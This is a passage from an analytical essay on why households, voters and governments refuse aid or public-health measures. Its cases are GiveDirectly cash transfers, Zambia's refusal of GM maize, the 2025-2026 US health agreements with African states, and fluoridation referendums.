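The offer has lowered her confidence from 95 to 66 per cent, although the stranger has done nothing wrong. The size of the drop depends on how much more likely a dishonest stranger is than an honest one to make the offer. If both were equally likely to offer her a bag of sugar, that offer would leave her confidence at 95 per cent.

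A good explanation can restore most of her lost confidence. If she learns that the stranger works for a charity that routinely makes such payments, she might raise the first probability from 0.01 to 0.08, which would raise her confidence from 66 to about 94 per cent. Under the threshold rule from the first section, whether 66 per cent is enough depends on what she fears. It is plenty if the worst outcome is that the money never arrives, but far too little if she might lose a child.

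Experiments have found this kind of suspicion in other settings. The psychologist Andrew Vonasch and his colleagues offered people a free cookie, and offered some of them money to eat it. RNZ's *Too good to be true* recounts that people offered the money wondered whether someone had poisoned the cookie, or whether they would owe a favour afterwards. The British Psychological Society's *Overly good deals put us off* reports that distrustful people suspected more hidden costs, and that people were more willing to take an unusually good offer when given a reason for it. For example, very cheap flights put people off less when they heard that the seats were uncomfortable.

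But suspicion doesn't always lead to refusal. In *People Perceive More Phantom Costs From Autonomous Agents*, Lebrun, Bartneck and colleagues (2025) asked 855 Americans to imagine buying a used car worth about $30,000 for either $29,900 or $5,000. The low price made them more suspicious of the car, the seller and the seller's manager, but also more likely to buy. When the seller was a robot, people thought it less self-interested, suspected it less and were more willing to take the large discount. Nobody was risking real money, which may have made the bargain easier to accept. The suspicion of the manager resembles the fear in Homa Bay, where people could like the field officer at the door and still fear whoever had sent her.

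### A village in Malawi that changed its mind

GiveDirectly's *A Bizarre Baraza* (2019) describes a later refusal by a village of about 70 households in Malawi. The chief was away when the staff arrived for the introductory meeting. Rain had destroyed many houses, and their owners had moved in with relatives, so the list of households was incomplete. GiveDirectly meant to pay every household, but many charities in Malawi choose only a few, and the villagers feared that some families would get nothing. The staff could not convince them otherwise and left after people crowded round and shouted at them to go.

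Only five women and the chief came to a second meeting. GiveDirectly then paid other villages nearby, and the chief, who had seen the money help people in one of them, went to its office to ask for another chance. The third meeting was full, and people danced. The provider and the offer had stayed the same, but the villagers had now seen their neighbours receive the money and knew what they stood to lose by refusing.

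### What the choice of cash rules out

A parent who refuses a vaccine may doubt that it works or fear its side effects, but nobody in Homa Bay doubted that $1,000 would buy a roof or pay school fees. Distance was not the problem, because GiveDirectly's staff came to people's homes. Households were also not in a good position to bargain by refusing, since GiveDirectly enrolled other families instead and stayed about 10 per cent ahead of its target in Kenya. That leaves distrust and discomfort with unearned money as the most likely causes.

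It is much less certain how many households reached that judgement for themselves. Neighbours heard the same sermons and gossip, and a family might refuse mainly because the family next door had. Local refusal rates were between 20 and 80 per cent, as one would expect if a few influential people or stories swayed whole villages. In the Malawian village, a woman named Fione had wanted the staff to stay but was "overpowered" by the others. GiveDirectly's *Comments on participation figures* (2016) lists "pressure or threats from local elites" among the reasons people stay out of aid programmes in general. Such pressure can lead people to refuse even when they do not distrust the provider.

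The case also lacks a proper comparison between providers, because nobody else, such as a local church, offered the same grant in Homa Bay. Siaya is the nearest substitute, but people there had the Obama story and, by 2015, had seen GiveDirectly pay their neighbours for four years.

People in Homa Bay had some reason to be cautious, because the charity was new to them and its offer had no precedent. One woman told Schmidt that a field officer had promised her money three years earlier. It never came because she was in the control group of a trial, but she suspected the village elder of stealing it. Experiences like hers were a reason to doubt promises of cash and to ask who was behind them, but not evidence of child sacrifice.

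Schmidt also asks in The Elephant whether an unelected foreign charity had the right to run its programme where almost half the people had refused it. GiveDirectly did let each household decide, and more than half wanted the money. In Uganda, fewer than one household in a hundred had refused, yet the government announced a ban on GiveDirectly in September 2020, as Schmidt notes.

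## Governments that refused food and health aid

Uganda's ban on GiveDirectly stopped payments that almost every household there had been willing to take. Governments have turned down much larger offers on their citizens' behalf, including food during a shortage and money for HIV treatment. Zambia's government refused American maize in 2002 and did not reverse its decision. In 2026 it resisted an American health agreement for months, then signed a revised version.

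### Genetically modified maize in Zambia, 2002

Erratic rain ruined harvests across much of southern Africa in 2002. Zambia's cereal harvest was a third below its five-year average, according to GAO's *Foreign Assistance* (2003), an audit for the US Congress. The journalist Mantell (2002) reported that about 2.3 million Zambians faced severe food shortages. *Feeding the famine?* (Zerbe, 2004) gives 2.9 million, about a quarter of the population, and estimates that they needed 224,000 tonnes of food aid.

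The United States offered about half of the food the region needed. Much of it was whole-kernel maize that could include genetically modified (GM) varieties. By mid-August Zambia had banned all GM imports, including cargoes already at sea, and the World Food Programme, the UN agency distributing the aid, had to withdraw its stocks from the country (Bennett, in *Food aid logistics and the southern Africa emergency*). President Levy Mwanawasa sent a team of scientists abroad to investigate, and at the end of October his government made the refusal final.

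According to Zerbe, the scientists gave three reasons. They thought nobody had settled whether GM food was toxic, caused allergies or spread antibiotic resistance. They feared that GM maize would crossbreed with local varieties. They also warned that growing it could endanger exports to the European Union, especially of baby corn, honey and organic food.

The safety argument was the weakest of the three. UN agencies had jointly stated in August that there was no scientific evidence of a risk to human health, and Americans had been eating GM food since 1996. Even someone who doubted those assurances had to weigh a speculative harm against existing hunger. The concern about local varieties was more reasonable, because some families would have planted the kernels instead of eating them, and nobody could have reversed the spread of the pollen.

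Milling GM maize removes the danger to a country's seed stock, since ground maize can't grow. Malawi, Mozambique and Zimbabwe all asked for milled grain. Lesotho did too but soon backed down, and Swaziland accepted whole kernels without objection. Zerbe points out that both Lesotho and Swaziland depended on preferential trade access to the United States. Zambia refused even milled GM maize, so the danger to its seed stock cannot explain the whole decision. Zerbe thinks the European market mattered a great deal, and Zambian growers who sold organic baby corn to British supermarkets had taken their worries to the president.

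American officials made it easy to suspect their motives. One told a reporter that "beggars can't be choosers", and the US ambassador to the WFP called the refusal a crime against humanity. The United States would not mill the grain or give cash to buy food elsewhere, saying that milling cost too much and that there was not enough non-GM grain. *The other side of the story from Zambia* (Killeen, 2002) describes a public meeting that August at which people became angry with the United States for offering no choice. Zerbe argues that the aid was mainly meant to open African markets to American biotechnology.

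The United States had a commercial interest in GM crops, but its refusal to mill the maize it donated also has a practical explanation. American farmers did not keep GM and ordinary maize apart, and milling the grain would have used up money during an emergency. A donor with no plan to take over African farming could have done the same. But the United States could not expect much trust after insulting the people who asked questions.

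Zambia objected mainly to the GM maize itself, though distrust of the United States probably made American assurances about its safety less convincing. The country went on taking food from the WFP, which had been distributing the banned maize. By January 2003 the agency had supplied 80,000 tons of non-GM food, according to a news report reposted by GMWatch, which campaigns against GM crops, as *GM-free food aid to Zambia* (2003). No other donor offered Zambia the same GM maize, so nobody can say whether the government would have accepted it from another country.

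The consequences for Zambians are hard to measure because GAO's figures cover six countries and do not isolate Zambia. GAO found that imports and aid closed about 93 per cent of the region's cereal gap and averted famine, but came too late to prevent widespread hunger. It also found that Zambia's refusal and its neighbours' milling requirements delayed the aid and made it more expensive. According to GMWatch's *No one dying because of GM rejection* (2002), WFP head James Morris acknowledged that the refusal might not cause any deaths, though GMWatch had an interest in publicising the remark.

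Morris also said that relief across the region would have suffered badly if every country had done the same (Mantell). Zambia's refusal therefore did less harm because its neighbours did not copy it. Even so, hungry villagers in the southern district of Monze broke into WFP sheds and took the banned maize, according to another report that GMWatch reposted (2002).

### What the United States asked for in return for health aid

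In 2025 the Trump administration dismantled the US Agency for International Development and began replacing its health programmes with agreements negotiated country by country. Most run for about five years, and the United States gradually reduces its funding while the other government increases its own. By 8 October 2026 the State Department had signed 36 agreements totalling $27.2 billion, including $16.1 billion from the United States, according to allAfrica's *U.S. and Zambia Sign Global Health Partnership* (2026).

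The disputes have been about data and specimens; few governments object in principle to paying more for their own clinics. Human Rights Watch's *Human Rights Assessment of the 2025-2026 US Bilateral Health Agreements* (2026) covers the agreements with Ethiopia, Kenya, Liberia, Mozambique, Nigeria, Rwanda and Uganda. Six of the seven require the government to negotiate a broad data-sharing arrangement with the United States. All seven give American auditors access to data at a random sample of health facilities, up to 5 per cent of them in most countries. A government that refuses could lose its funding.

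Human Rights Watch worries that the data could include individual patients' HIV status, treatment and maternity records. It infers this from the agreements' vagueness and did not find a clause demanding named records. Some governments won protections. Uganda's agreement, for example, requires data sharing to comply with Ugandan privacy law. But the agreements leave most details to later negotiations, and the State Department has not published the data-sharing agreements that followed (Public Citizen's *U.S. Bilateral Health Agreements*).

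At least nine African governments have agreed to send samples and data on dangerous new diseases within five days of an American request, according to *Zambia to sign revised U.S. health deal* (Zimba, 2026). The United States may pass them to up to ten American organisations outside government, which can use them to develop tests and treatments. The country that supplied the samples would get the resulting products only after the United States had met its own needs, and would have to pay for them.

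American officials describe specimen sharing as normal practice that helps everyone respond to outbreaks, and laboratories do need samples quickly. Critics object that the agreements require one side to hand over samples without requiring the other to provide the medicine. African governments had recently faced this problem when rich countries bought up vaccines early in the COVID-19 pandemic while poorer ones waited.

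The United States had its own reasons for distrust. In 2025 it announced it would withdraw $50 million a year from Zambia's health sector over what it called "systemic theft" of donated medicines. Such theft could reasonably justify audits, but not conditions involving virus samples or copper.

### The link to Zambia's minerals

*Zambia’s Draft Memorandum of Understanding With the U.S. Government*, a draft health agreement published by the campaign group Health GAP, would have ended all the funding immediately if the two governments failed to agree on a separate "Bilateral Compact" by 1 April 2026. The compact is secret, but Human Rights Watch cites a New York Times report that it would require major changes in how Zambia, Africa's second-largest copper producer, governs its mining.

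The newspaper also obtained a draft memo to the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, which said that the United States might have to show it was willing to "publicly take support away from Zambia on a massive scale" to make progress on its priorities. A State Department official, Nick Checker, replied in March that "we are not seeking anything at Zambia's expense", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports. He denied that Zambia would lose by the result, but his statement did not deny that the two negotiations were linked.

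The draft also offered Zambia $1.012 billion over five years, less than the $1.5 billion its government had announced in November 2025. Health GAP calculates that this was 53 per cent below the 2024 rate of funding. In return for the five years of aid, Zambia would have had to share information on dangerous pathogens for 25 years. In May 2026 its foreign minister confirmed that talks had stalled over minerals and data (Africanews' *Zambia says US health funding talks stalled over minerals, data terms* (2026)).

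### Zimbabwe and Ghana turn the money down

Zimbabwe's president, Emmerson Mnangagwa, ordered his officials to stop negotiating a health aid agreement with the United States that would have brought $367 million over five years. The letter conveying his order, dated 23 December 2025, cites a threat to national sovereignty (allAfrica's *U.S. to End $367m Health Aid Program in Zimbabwe After Talks Collapse*). When the decision became public in February, a government spokesman explained that the United States would not share its own disease data in return or guarantee access to products developed from Zimbabwean samples.

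The US embassy disputed later versions of this account. In August the information minister, Zhemu Soda, told parliament that the Americans had wanted private health data for research and that "we did not know the intention". The embassy called the claim about private data "categorically false". It said it had asked only for co-investment, financial transparency and specimens during outbreaks, which it considered reasonable. It added that Zimbabweans had benefited from American treatments and vaccines for decades (allAfrica's *U.S. Disputes Zimbabwean Govt's Recent Account On $365 Million Health Deal* (2026)).

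The embassy's reply answers Soda better than the original objection. American programmes had plainly helped Zimbabweans, which is good evidence that the offer was not a cover for hurting them. But past help is not a promise about future vaccines, and the standard specimen terms contain no firm promise either. The embassy also confirmed that specimens were a condition of the offer.

In September Ambassador Pamela Tremont announced that all US-supported health programmes in Zimbabwe would end that month. She said the United States respected the country's "sovereign decision" and was arranging a handover (ZimLive, *US ends health programmes in Zimbabwe after government rejects MOU*, 2026).

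Ghana gave up much less money. Its agreement was worth $109 million over five years, whereas the United States had spent $96 million on health there in 2024 alone, according to Graphic Online's *Why Ghana rejected US health aid deal over sensitive data sharing concerns*. The yearly offer was thus less than a quarter of what the United States spent in 2024. Associated Press' *Ghana becomes the latest African country to reject a US health deal* quotes the head of Ghana's Data Protection Commission as saying that the requested access to data "went far beyond what would typically be required". DW's *Why Ghana walked away from a US health deal* (2026) reports that the agreement would have broken domestic law and bypassed parliament, and that a government source called the American negotiators "hostile". Ghana asked for a new agreement, so its refusal was partly an attempt to get a better offer.

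### Zambia signs

Zambia signed a health funding deal with the United States on 8 October 2026. The United States plans to provide $1.52 billion over five years, and Zambia has committed $975 million of new money. The health minister, Roma Chilengi, said that the deal no longer included the specimen clause and that Zambia would share only the information needed to monitor American-funded programmes (allAfrica's *Zambia Finalises U.S.$1.5 Bln Us Health Funding Deal* (2026)).

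| Offer | US money over five years ($ million) | Average per year ($ million) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghana | 109 | 22 | Refused; sought a new agreement |
| Zimbabwe | 367 | 73 | Refused; US programmes ended |
| Zambia, leaked draft | 1,012 | 202 | Not signed |
| Zambia, final agreement | 1,520 | 304 | Signed |

Zambia seems to have gained by holding out. It got 50% more than the leaked draft offered, though only about what its government had first announced. Chilengi said that his ministry had never seen a version that mentioned minerals, according to Zimba (2026), in *US, Zambia sign $2.49B health financing pact*. That is hard to reconcile with the leaked draft and with the Zambian foreign minister's complaints. The two governments will negotiate a separate minerals deal, which is still open according to Motsoeneng (2026), in *Zambia agrees health deal with US after resolving dispute*.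 Public Citizen's list has only the unsigned draft of Zambia's health agreement, so the public has to rely on the minister's account of what changed.

### Distrust of the donor or objection to the terms

Zambia refused an American offer of health aid, then accepted another with different clauses. Changing the clauses would not have helped if its government had simply been unwilling to take American aid. An observer who saw only the months of refusal could easily have mistaken its objection to the conditions for a rejection of the United States.

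The signature does not show that Zambia's government came to trust the United States, however. By the threshold rule from the first section, an offer is worth

pB − (1 − p)H − C.

Suppose the benefit B is 10, the hidden harm H is 20, the loss C from accepting even a genuine offer is 3, and the probability p that the donor means well is 0.7. The offer is then worth 7 − 6 − 3 = −2, and the government should refuse. If the donor drops the data and specimen clauses, a hostile donor could do less damage and the government loses less by accepting a genuine offer. With H at 5 and C at 0, the offer is worth 7 − 1.5 = 5.5, and the government should accept, although it trusts the donor no more than before.

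A more trusted donor could have achieved the same result with the original terms. With those terms and p at 0.95, the offer is worth 9.5 − 1 − 3 = 5.5. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate a possibility that Zambia's case does not test. The case shows that changing the terms was enough to change the decision, but not whether Zambia would have accepted the original terms from another donor, such as Norway, because nobody else made the offer.

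Even the evidence about terms is imperfect, because the money had also increased since the leaked draft. In Zimbabwe, distrust of motives seems to have played a larger part, judging by Soda's remark about not knowing the Americans' intention. The terms there did not change, so nobody knows whether better ones would have been enough.

An experiment can vary the source of an intervention separately from its terms. Kreps, Prasad and colleagues (2020), in *Factors Associated With US Adults' Likelihood of Accepting COVID-19 Vaccination*, asked 1,971 Americans to choose between hypothetical vaccines whose features varied at random. People were 13 percentage points less likely to choose a vaccine if it came from China instead of the United States, and 4 points less likely if it came from Britain. Raising its effectiveness from 50 to 90 per cent made them 16 points more likely to choose it, so a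 much better product could roughly make up for an unpopular source. The participants were not in need of aid, and some probably treated the country of origin as a clue to quality, so the numbers don't transfer to Zambia or Zimbabwe.

### Refusing on other people's behalf

Households in Homa Bay that refused cash gave up money they would have received themselves, but when a government refuses aid, as Kano's governor did with the polio vaccine, most of the harm falls on people who had no part in the decision.

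Zimbabwe has more than 1.2 million patients on HIV treatment. Public health physicians urged the Zimbabwean and US governments to keep talking about health funding. The national network of people living with HIV accepted the government's sovereign right to decide, but warned that ending the talks could disrupt treatment (allAfrica's *HIV Groups Fear Treatment Disruptions After U.S. Health Funding Talks Collapse* (2026)). The government had told the Americans that it was ready to sustain the programmes itself. In July it launched a national health plan with more money, but not enough to fill the gap, according to Moyo's *Health Crisis Looms For Zimbabwe Following US Withdrawal Of Aid* (2026).

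Forecasts of the damage vary widely. In *Case study of PEPFAR funding cuts on HIV infections and deaths*, Apollo, Yeo and colleagues projected 85,000 additional infections and 25,000 additional deaths if the cuts that the United States made in January 2025 to PEPFAR, its main HIV programme, lasted until 2030. Moyo cites another projection of more than 75,000 new infections within a year if PEPFAR withdrew completely and nobody replaced any of the money.

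Neither figure measures the effect of Zimbabwe's refusal. Apollo and colleagues modelled cuts that came almost a year before Mnangagwa's order, and the other projection assumes the government does nothing. Moyo also reports that malaria deaths by mid-April had risen from 85 to 174 in a year, but that rise came months before the United States ended its remaining programmes. Save the Children attributes it partly to earlier American cuts, which closed the country's largest malaria programme ahead of schedule, and partly to heavy rain. The refusal will probably cause deaths, but it is too early to say how many.

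A government can still have good reasons to refuse something that most patients would accept. A woman who needs HIV drugs gains a great deal from the agreement and bears only a tiny share of the loss from giving away virus samples, so she and everyone else in her position would sensibly accept it. Only their government can bargain with Washington over future vaccines. Zambia's patients ended up with both the funding and fewer conditions because their government did not sign the first draft.

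Bargaining this way risks other people's health and can fail, as it has so far in Zimbabwe. It is also much easier for officials who can afford private doctors. The Zambian villagers who broke into the food sheds evidently weighed the risks of GM maize differently from the ministers who banned it.

Politicians and citizens may also want different things from aid in general. In *Who Controls Foreign Aid?* (2017), Findley, Harris and colleagues described two real development projects to members of Uganda's parliament and a representative sample of Ugandans, randomly varying the named funder. Members of parliament supported the projects more when their own government was the funder, while citizens supported them more when the money came from abroad. The difference was clearest among people who thought the government was corrupt. Findley and colleagues conclude that both groups expected foreign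 donors to control the money more tightly, which politicians disliked and citizens welcomed. Supporting a project in a survey differs from agreeing to give up medical data for it, but the result is a reason to doubt that a government's refusal reflects what its citizens would have chosen.

Accepting aid can also harm people who were not consulted. Human Rights Watch notes that patients in Liberia and Mozambique, which have no comprehensive data protection laws, may never learn that American auditors have seen their records. Kenya was the first country to sign, but its courts suspended the agreement over this issue.

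The government offering aid also shares responsibility for lost treatment. The United States made HIV drugs conditional on virus samples, and in Zambia's case it apparently considered making them conditional on copper as well. Mnangagwa could have signed, but the United States could also have kept paying for drugs while the two sides argued about the samples.

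## Water fluoridation votes

Voters in a town's fluoride referendum are in much the same position as Zambia's ministers, because they decide for other people's children as well as their own. Fluoridation means adding fluoride, a mineral, to public drinking water to reduce tooth decay. Most water already contains a little, and American cities that fluoridate aim for about 0.7 milligrams per litre. Everyone on the same pipes gets the same water, so a resident who doesn't want fluoride has to buy bottled water or a filter, and one who wants it can't get it from the tap if the town votes no.

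According to the American Dental Association's *Fluoridation FAQs*, fluoride that children swallow strengthens the enamel of teeth that have not yet come through. After teeth come through, fluoride helps rebuild weakened enamel and can reverse early decay. Fluoride toothpaste also repairs enamel, so fluoridated water adds less benefit now than it did in the 1940s.

### How fluoride ended up on the ballot

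In the early 1900s a dentist in Colorado Springs noticed that many of his patients had mottled teeth with unusually few cavities. He linked the lack of cavities to the high natural level of fluoride in the local water, according to High Country News, a magazine about the American West. In 1945 the US Public Health Service began testing the idea on whole cities. Grand Rapids, Michigan, added fluoride in a trial planned to last 15 years, while Muskegon left its water untreated for comparison. According to ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, Muskegon's officials decided after six years that they could not keep fluoride from their own children any longer. They withdrew, which ended the comparison early.

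Supporters at first credited fluoridation with cutting decay by 65 per cent, at a time when many Americans had dentures while still young. Fluoridation was also cheap, and nobody had to remember to do anything. The Tuskegee study, which the Public Health Service was running in the same years, can't explain the early opposition to fluoride because the public did not learn of the study until 1972.

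Fluoridation spread quickly in the 1950s and met strong resistance almost at once. *The sociology of the fluoridation controversy* (Martin, 1989) lists three main objections: that supporters exaggerated the benefits, that fluoride could harm some people, and that putting it in the water forced medicine on everyone. The John Birch Society, a far-right group, called it a communist plot. Voters have rejected fluoridation in nearly 60 per cent of the ballots held on it since 1950, according to High Country News.

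Nearly three-quarters of Americans were still drinking fluoridated water by 2010, because many local governments had adopted it without a referendum. The 60 per cent figure is also a poor measure of public opinion, since towns tend to hold referendums when opponents have already organised. The shift in opinion during campaigns puzzled researchers. Polls often found large majorities in favour of fluoridation before a campaign began, but it then lost the vote.

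### Alienation and confusion

The most popular explanation among social scientists was alienation. On this view, people who feel powerless vote against fluoride because a referendum gives them a rare chance to defeat doctors and officials. This explanation is closest to refusing an intervention because of who provides it, since such voters would be rejecting the people behind fluoridation more than the fluoride.

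The evidence for the alienation explanation came from opponents' leaflets, interviews with their leaders and small attitude surveys. Martin notes that campaign leaders are unlikely to be typical of everyone who votes with them. Alienation also doesn't explain the swing in opinion during campaigns, because people do not usually become alienated from society in a few months.

Sapolsky proposed in the late 1960s that voters were confused because they heard apparent experts on both sides and couldn't tell that the American Dental Association, for example, carried more authority than the American Academy of Nutrition. In his account, they learned only that experts disagreed and voted no to be safe, whether or not they distrusted the city.

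The city council in Portland, Oregon, voted 5–0 in September 2012 to start fluoridating, but opponents forced a referendum the following May. They cited a National Academy of Sciences report on high levels of fluoride, although its writers had said it had nothing to do with water fluoridation. They also pointed to traces of arsenic and lead that were far below official safety limits. Support fell from over half to 39 per cent. The swing had been even sharper in Hillsboro, also in Oregon, where voters approved fluoridation in 1952 and rejected it in 1953, according to the City of Hillsboro.

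Besides the confusion, some voters in Portland may have been punishing the council for how it had behaved. Kim Kaminski, who campaigned against fluoride, told High Country News that the council had "rammed it through" and that this put off "even people who might have supported it under other circumstances". She was not a neutral observer, and nobody measured how many voters felt that way.

If confused voters choose what seems safe, they should tend to keep the water they already have. Some recent votes fit this pattern. Portland and Hillsboro declined to start fluoridating. Brigham City, Utah, voted overwhelmingly to keep fluoride in 2023 (TDA's *Utah city defeats ballot measure to remove fluoride from drinking water* (2023)), and Rutland, Vermont, kept it in March 2024 by 2,031 votes to 1,334 (ADA News' *ADA program helps voters reject anti-fluoridation measure*). The exceptions are Waterloo,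 Ontario, which voted to stop fluoridating, and Calgary, Alberta, which voted to start again. Six votes are not a proper sample, but they suggest that the same caution can lead voters either to keep fluoride or to reject it.

### An experiment in Waterloo

Waterloo's voters ended fluoridation in a 2010 referendum. In June 2012, researchers telephoned 376 randomly chosen residents to test whether hearing who supported or opposed fluoridation affected their views. They told some that a national advocacy group opposed it and others that the government and the World Health Organization supported it. A control group heard neither message.

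People who heard about an advocacy group's criticism of fluoridation saw less benefit in it than the control group did, and less than people who heard about two official endorsements. Hearing about the endorsements made no difference compared with the control group.

The statistical evidence is weak, however. The differences were significant only on a one-sided test, which counts only effects in the direction the researchers expected. The more usual two-sided test would give p-values of about 0.06 for the comparison with the control group and 0.10 for the comparison with people who heard of official support.

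The researchers suggest that the endorsements had no effect because most people already supported fluoridation, and learning that more public bodies agreed gave them little reason to change. Waterloo had also just held a referendum, so many residents probably knew the official position already. Either explanation would account for the result without any distrust of the government. The experiment also did not compare providers, because the city would have supplied the water in every version, and it measured perceived benefits instead of votes. It supports one part of the confusion explanation, that opposition from a credible-sounding group makes people think less of fluoride.

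### Who gets to decide

Crain, Katz and Rosenthal's 1969 study, which Martin describes, examined how more than 700 cities had dealt with fluoridation, rather than how individuals voted. Cities whose form of government gave residents little say usually adopted it. Cities with nonpartisan governments, which made it easier for residents to take part, were more likely to hold a referendum, which fluoridation usually lost. The study also found that "the most educated communities have most trouble with fluoridation", which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a revolt by the powerless.

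The study predicts fairly well where fluoridation succeeded in that period, but it does not explain why so many people wanted to stop it. The pattern also does not hold everywhere. Martin points out that officials in continental Europe decided against fluoridation without asking the public. Denmark's environment minister, for example, cited unanswered questions about health and the environment.

In Calgary, the public was more supportive of fluoridation than the politicians were. Alberta had stopped requiring a public vote on fluoridation, according to the Canadian Dental Association (2021), and the city council ended it in 2011. Ten years later, 62 per cent of voters supported bringing it back. Utah's legislature banned fluoridation less than two years after Brigham City voted to keep it.

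So public participation does not always hurt fluoridation. More generally, fluoridation is easy to stop wherever its opponents have a veto, and in the 1960s referendums gave them one. Local ballots also give opponents of other projects a veto. In November 2026, voters favoured limits on data centres in 40 of the 41 contests counted in *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026).

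### What researchers assumed about opponents

Martin's main complaint is that nearly all this research assumed fluoridation was right. Researchers then looked for what was wrong with opponents, such as poor education, alienation or confusion. Hardly anyone studied the psychology of leading supporters. Some researchers concluded that the public should not vote on such matters.

One of his examples is a 1977 survey that tested people who had signed an anti-fluoridation petition in Massachusetts on twelve statements. It found that signers who said they actually favoured fluoridation were better informed than those who really opposed it. But the correct answers included agreeing that fluoridation could reduce children's cavities by 50 to 60 per cent, and disagreeing that its long-term effects needed more testing. Some reputable scientists at the time would have been marked wrong on those questions.

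The answer counted as correct on the cavity question would be wrong today. ProPublica puts the current reduction in cavities at about 25 per cent. This shows the danger of grading people's knowledge against one side's claims, though it does not show that the opponents of 1977 had better evidence.

Martin also argues that opposing fluoridation can be a reasonable choice about values. Someone could accept that it probably prevents decay and still prefer to let people choose whether to take fluoride tablets. This is his best point, and it doesn't depend on his more controversial view that scientists settle facts partly through social negotiation, because two people can agree on every fact about fluoride and still disagree about whether a town should impose a small risk on everyone.

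He puts less emphasis on the practical problem that families have to buy the tablets and remember to give them. Children whose parents don't do this are also the most likely to miss dental visits. Voting against fluoridation leaves each family free to choose, but parents make that choice for their children.

### What fluoride in the water does now

The best summary of the benefit is a review by Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence. *Water fluoridation for the prevention of dental caries* (Iheozor-Ejiofor, Walsh and colleagues, 2024) examined 157 studies, none of them randomised. From two studies conducted after 1975, when fluoride toothpaste had become common, the reviewers estimated that starting fluoridation spares the average child 0.24 decayed, missing or filled baby teeth. The margin of error runs from a very slight harm to a benefit of about half a tooth. Cochrane's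 *Water fluoridation less effective now than in past* puts the figure from older studies at 2.1 teeth, although the reviewers have very little confidence in the older evidence.

The percentage reduction in tooth decay from fluoridation depends on how much decay children have to begin with. A reduction of 0.24 decayed teeth per child is 24 per cent if the average child has one decayed tooth, but only 8 per cent if the average is three. The British Dental Association stresses that fluoridation still appears to be good value for money because it costs so little per person. Rugg-Gunn, Lowry and colleagues (2026) argue in *Water fluoridation today* that fluoridated water adds to the effect of toothpaste.

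Supporters often say that fluoridation helps poor children most, but the evidence for this is limited. Cochrane did not find enough to support the claim. A study of 6.4 million dental patients in England found that people in fluoridated areas needed slightly fewer invasive treatments, but that fluoridation had no significant effect on inequality. In Canada, *Fluoridation cessation and oral health equity* found that children from poorer families had worse teeth in both Calgary, which had stopped fluoridating, and Edmonton, which still fluoridated.

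Fluoridation is also known to cause dental fluorosis, a discolouring of the enamel. At 0.7 parts per million, about 12 per cent of people have fluorosis noticeable enough to bother them. This estimate is uncertain too, but it means that Michigan's official statement in March 2025 that the recommended level has no adverse health effects was too strong.

The bigger worry is that fluoride may harm children's intelligence. In 2024 the US National Toxicology Program published a review that linked higher fluoride exposure to lower IQ in children. The review concerned levels more than twice the American recommendation and relied on studies from other countries. The programme called for more research into lower exposures. A federal judge relied partly on this work when he ruled the same year that fluoridation posed an "unreasonable risk" and that the Environmental Protection Agency had to act.

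In August 2026, HealthDay's *Study Raises New Questions About Fluoride Exposure During Pregnancy* reported on a government-funded study of American tap water and more than 2,500 children. Children whose mothers had more fluoride in their public water during pregnancy scored lower on fluid cognition, roughly the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The link was clearest in children under seven. This study is more relevant to an American town than the 2024 review, but it is observational, and places with more fluoride in the water may differ in other ways. Other research has found no link between fluoridation and IQ, according to Axios' *Fluoride ban efforts show RFK Jr.'s reach*. Harm at 0.7 milligrams is unproven, but a council can no longer dismiss the question by pointing to the dose.

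The smaller benefit also changes how sure a cautious voter needs to be. Fluoride protects teeth whether or not it harms the brain, so the rule from the Pakistan case applies. Accepting makes sense if

B > (1 − p)H,

where p is the probability that fluoridated water is harmless. Suppose that the dental benefit B is now 1 and the possible harm H is 20. Then p has to be above 0.95. Before fluoride toothpaste, the benefit may have been about nine times as large, going by the ratio of 2.1 to 0.24. With B at 9, p only has to be above 0.55. A voter who was 90 per cent sure that the water was harmless should have voted yes in 1955 but should vote no today. The value of H is invented, but caution was harder to justify when towns first rejected fluoride than it is now, unless voters then feared something much worse.

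### What happened in places that stopped

The best evidence on ending fluoridation comes from Calgary, because Edmonton, a similar city in the same province, kept fluoridating its water. About seven years after Calgary stopped, researchers examined around 2,600 seven-year-olds in each city. In Calgary, 64.8 per cent had cavities in their baby teeth, compared with 55.1 per cent in Edmonton (University of Calgary, 2021). The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for other differences between the children. Results for permanent teeth were less consistent, probably because the children had not had them for long (Canadian Dental Association, 2021).

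Critics of an earlier paper from the same project objected that it left out a 2009–10 survey, which came just before fluoridation ended and could show whether decay in Calgary was already rising. McLaren, Patterson and colleagues replied in *Fluoridation cessation* (2017) that the earlier paper was about decay on individual tooth surfaces, which the survey had not recorded. This is a fair reason for leaving the survey out, though comparing two cities can never rule out every other cause.

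Windsor, Ontario, stopped fluoridating its water in 2013. Over five years, the share of schoolchildren with decay or in need of urgent care rose by 51 per cent, and the council decided to bring fluoride back. Without a comparison city, it is unclear how much of that rise was due to stopping fluoridation. Iheozor-Ejiofor and colleagues found only one study of stopping that met their standards, and it was too weak to support a conclusion. Calgary's experience suggests that stopping probably does modest harm to children's teeth, but the size of the effect may differ between towns.

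### Doubts from the top

Opponents of fluoride spent decades arguing against the federal government. In February 2025 one of them, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., became its health secretary. He has called fluoride "industrial waste", and in April 2025 he said he would tell the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) to stop recommending fluoridation. The CDC still recommended fluoride on its website in February 2026, but by then the administration had dismantled the agency's oral health division, which used to advise towns on fluoridation.

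Utah became the first state to ban fluoridation in March 2025, and Florida followed in May. Sixteen more states introduced bills to restrict or ban it in the first weeks of 2026, Axios reports. Florida's ban overrode towns that wanted to keep fluoride, such as Bartow, which had voted 3–2 in March to do so. Nearly 20 other local boards in the state had already stopped fluoridating over concerns about its effect on IQ (WUSF, 2025).

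The EPA sets the maximum fluoride level for drinking water, now 4 milligrams per litre, but it can't order towns to add fluoride or forbid them from adding it at ordinary levels. In August 2026 the agency published its plan for a new assessment of fluoride's effects on children's brains and teeth, which could lead to a lower limit. According to EPA (2026), the next full review was not due until 2030, and the agency "will not prejudge any outcomes". As of early December it had not released a draft.

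In most states, towns still decide for themselves whether to fluoridate their water. In September 2026, the council in Two Rivers, Wisconsin, voted 7–2 to stop (Charniak, 2026, *Two Rivers City Council votes 7-2 to end fluoride*). DeForest, also in Wisconsin, stopped by a 4–3 vote in February 2025. Voters recalled an anti-fluoride trustee that September, but an attempt to bring fluoride back failed in March 2026 when a trustee who had voted to keep it changed sides (Urban Milwaukee).

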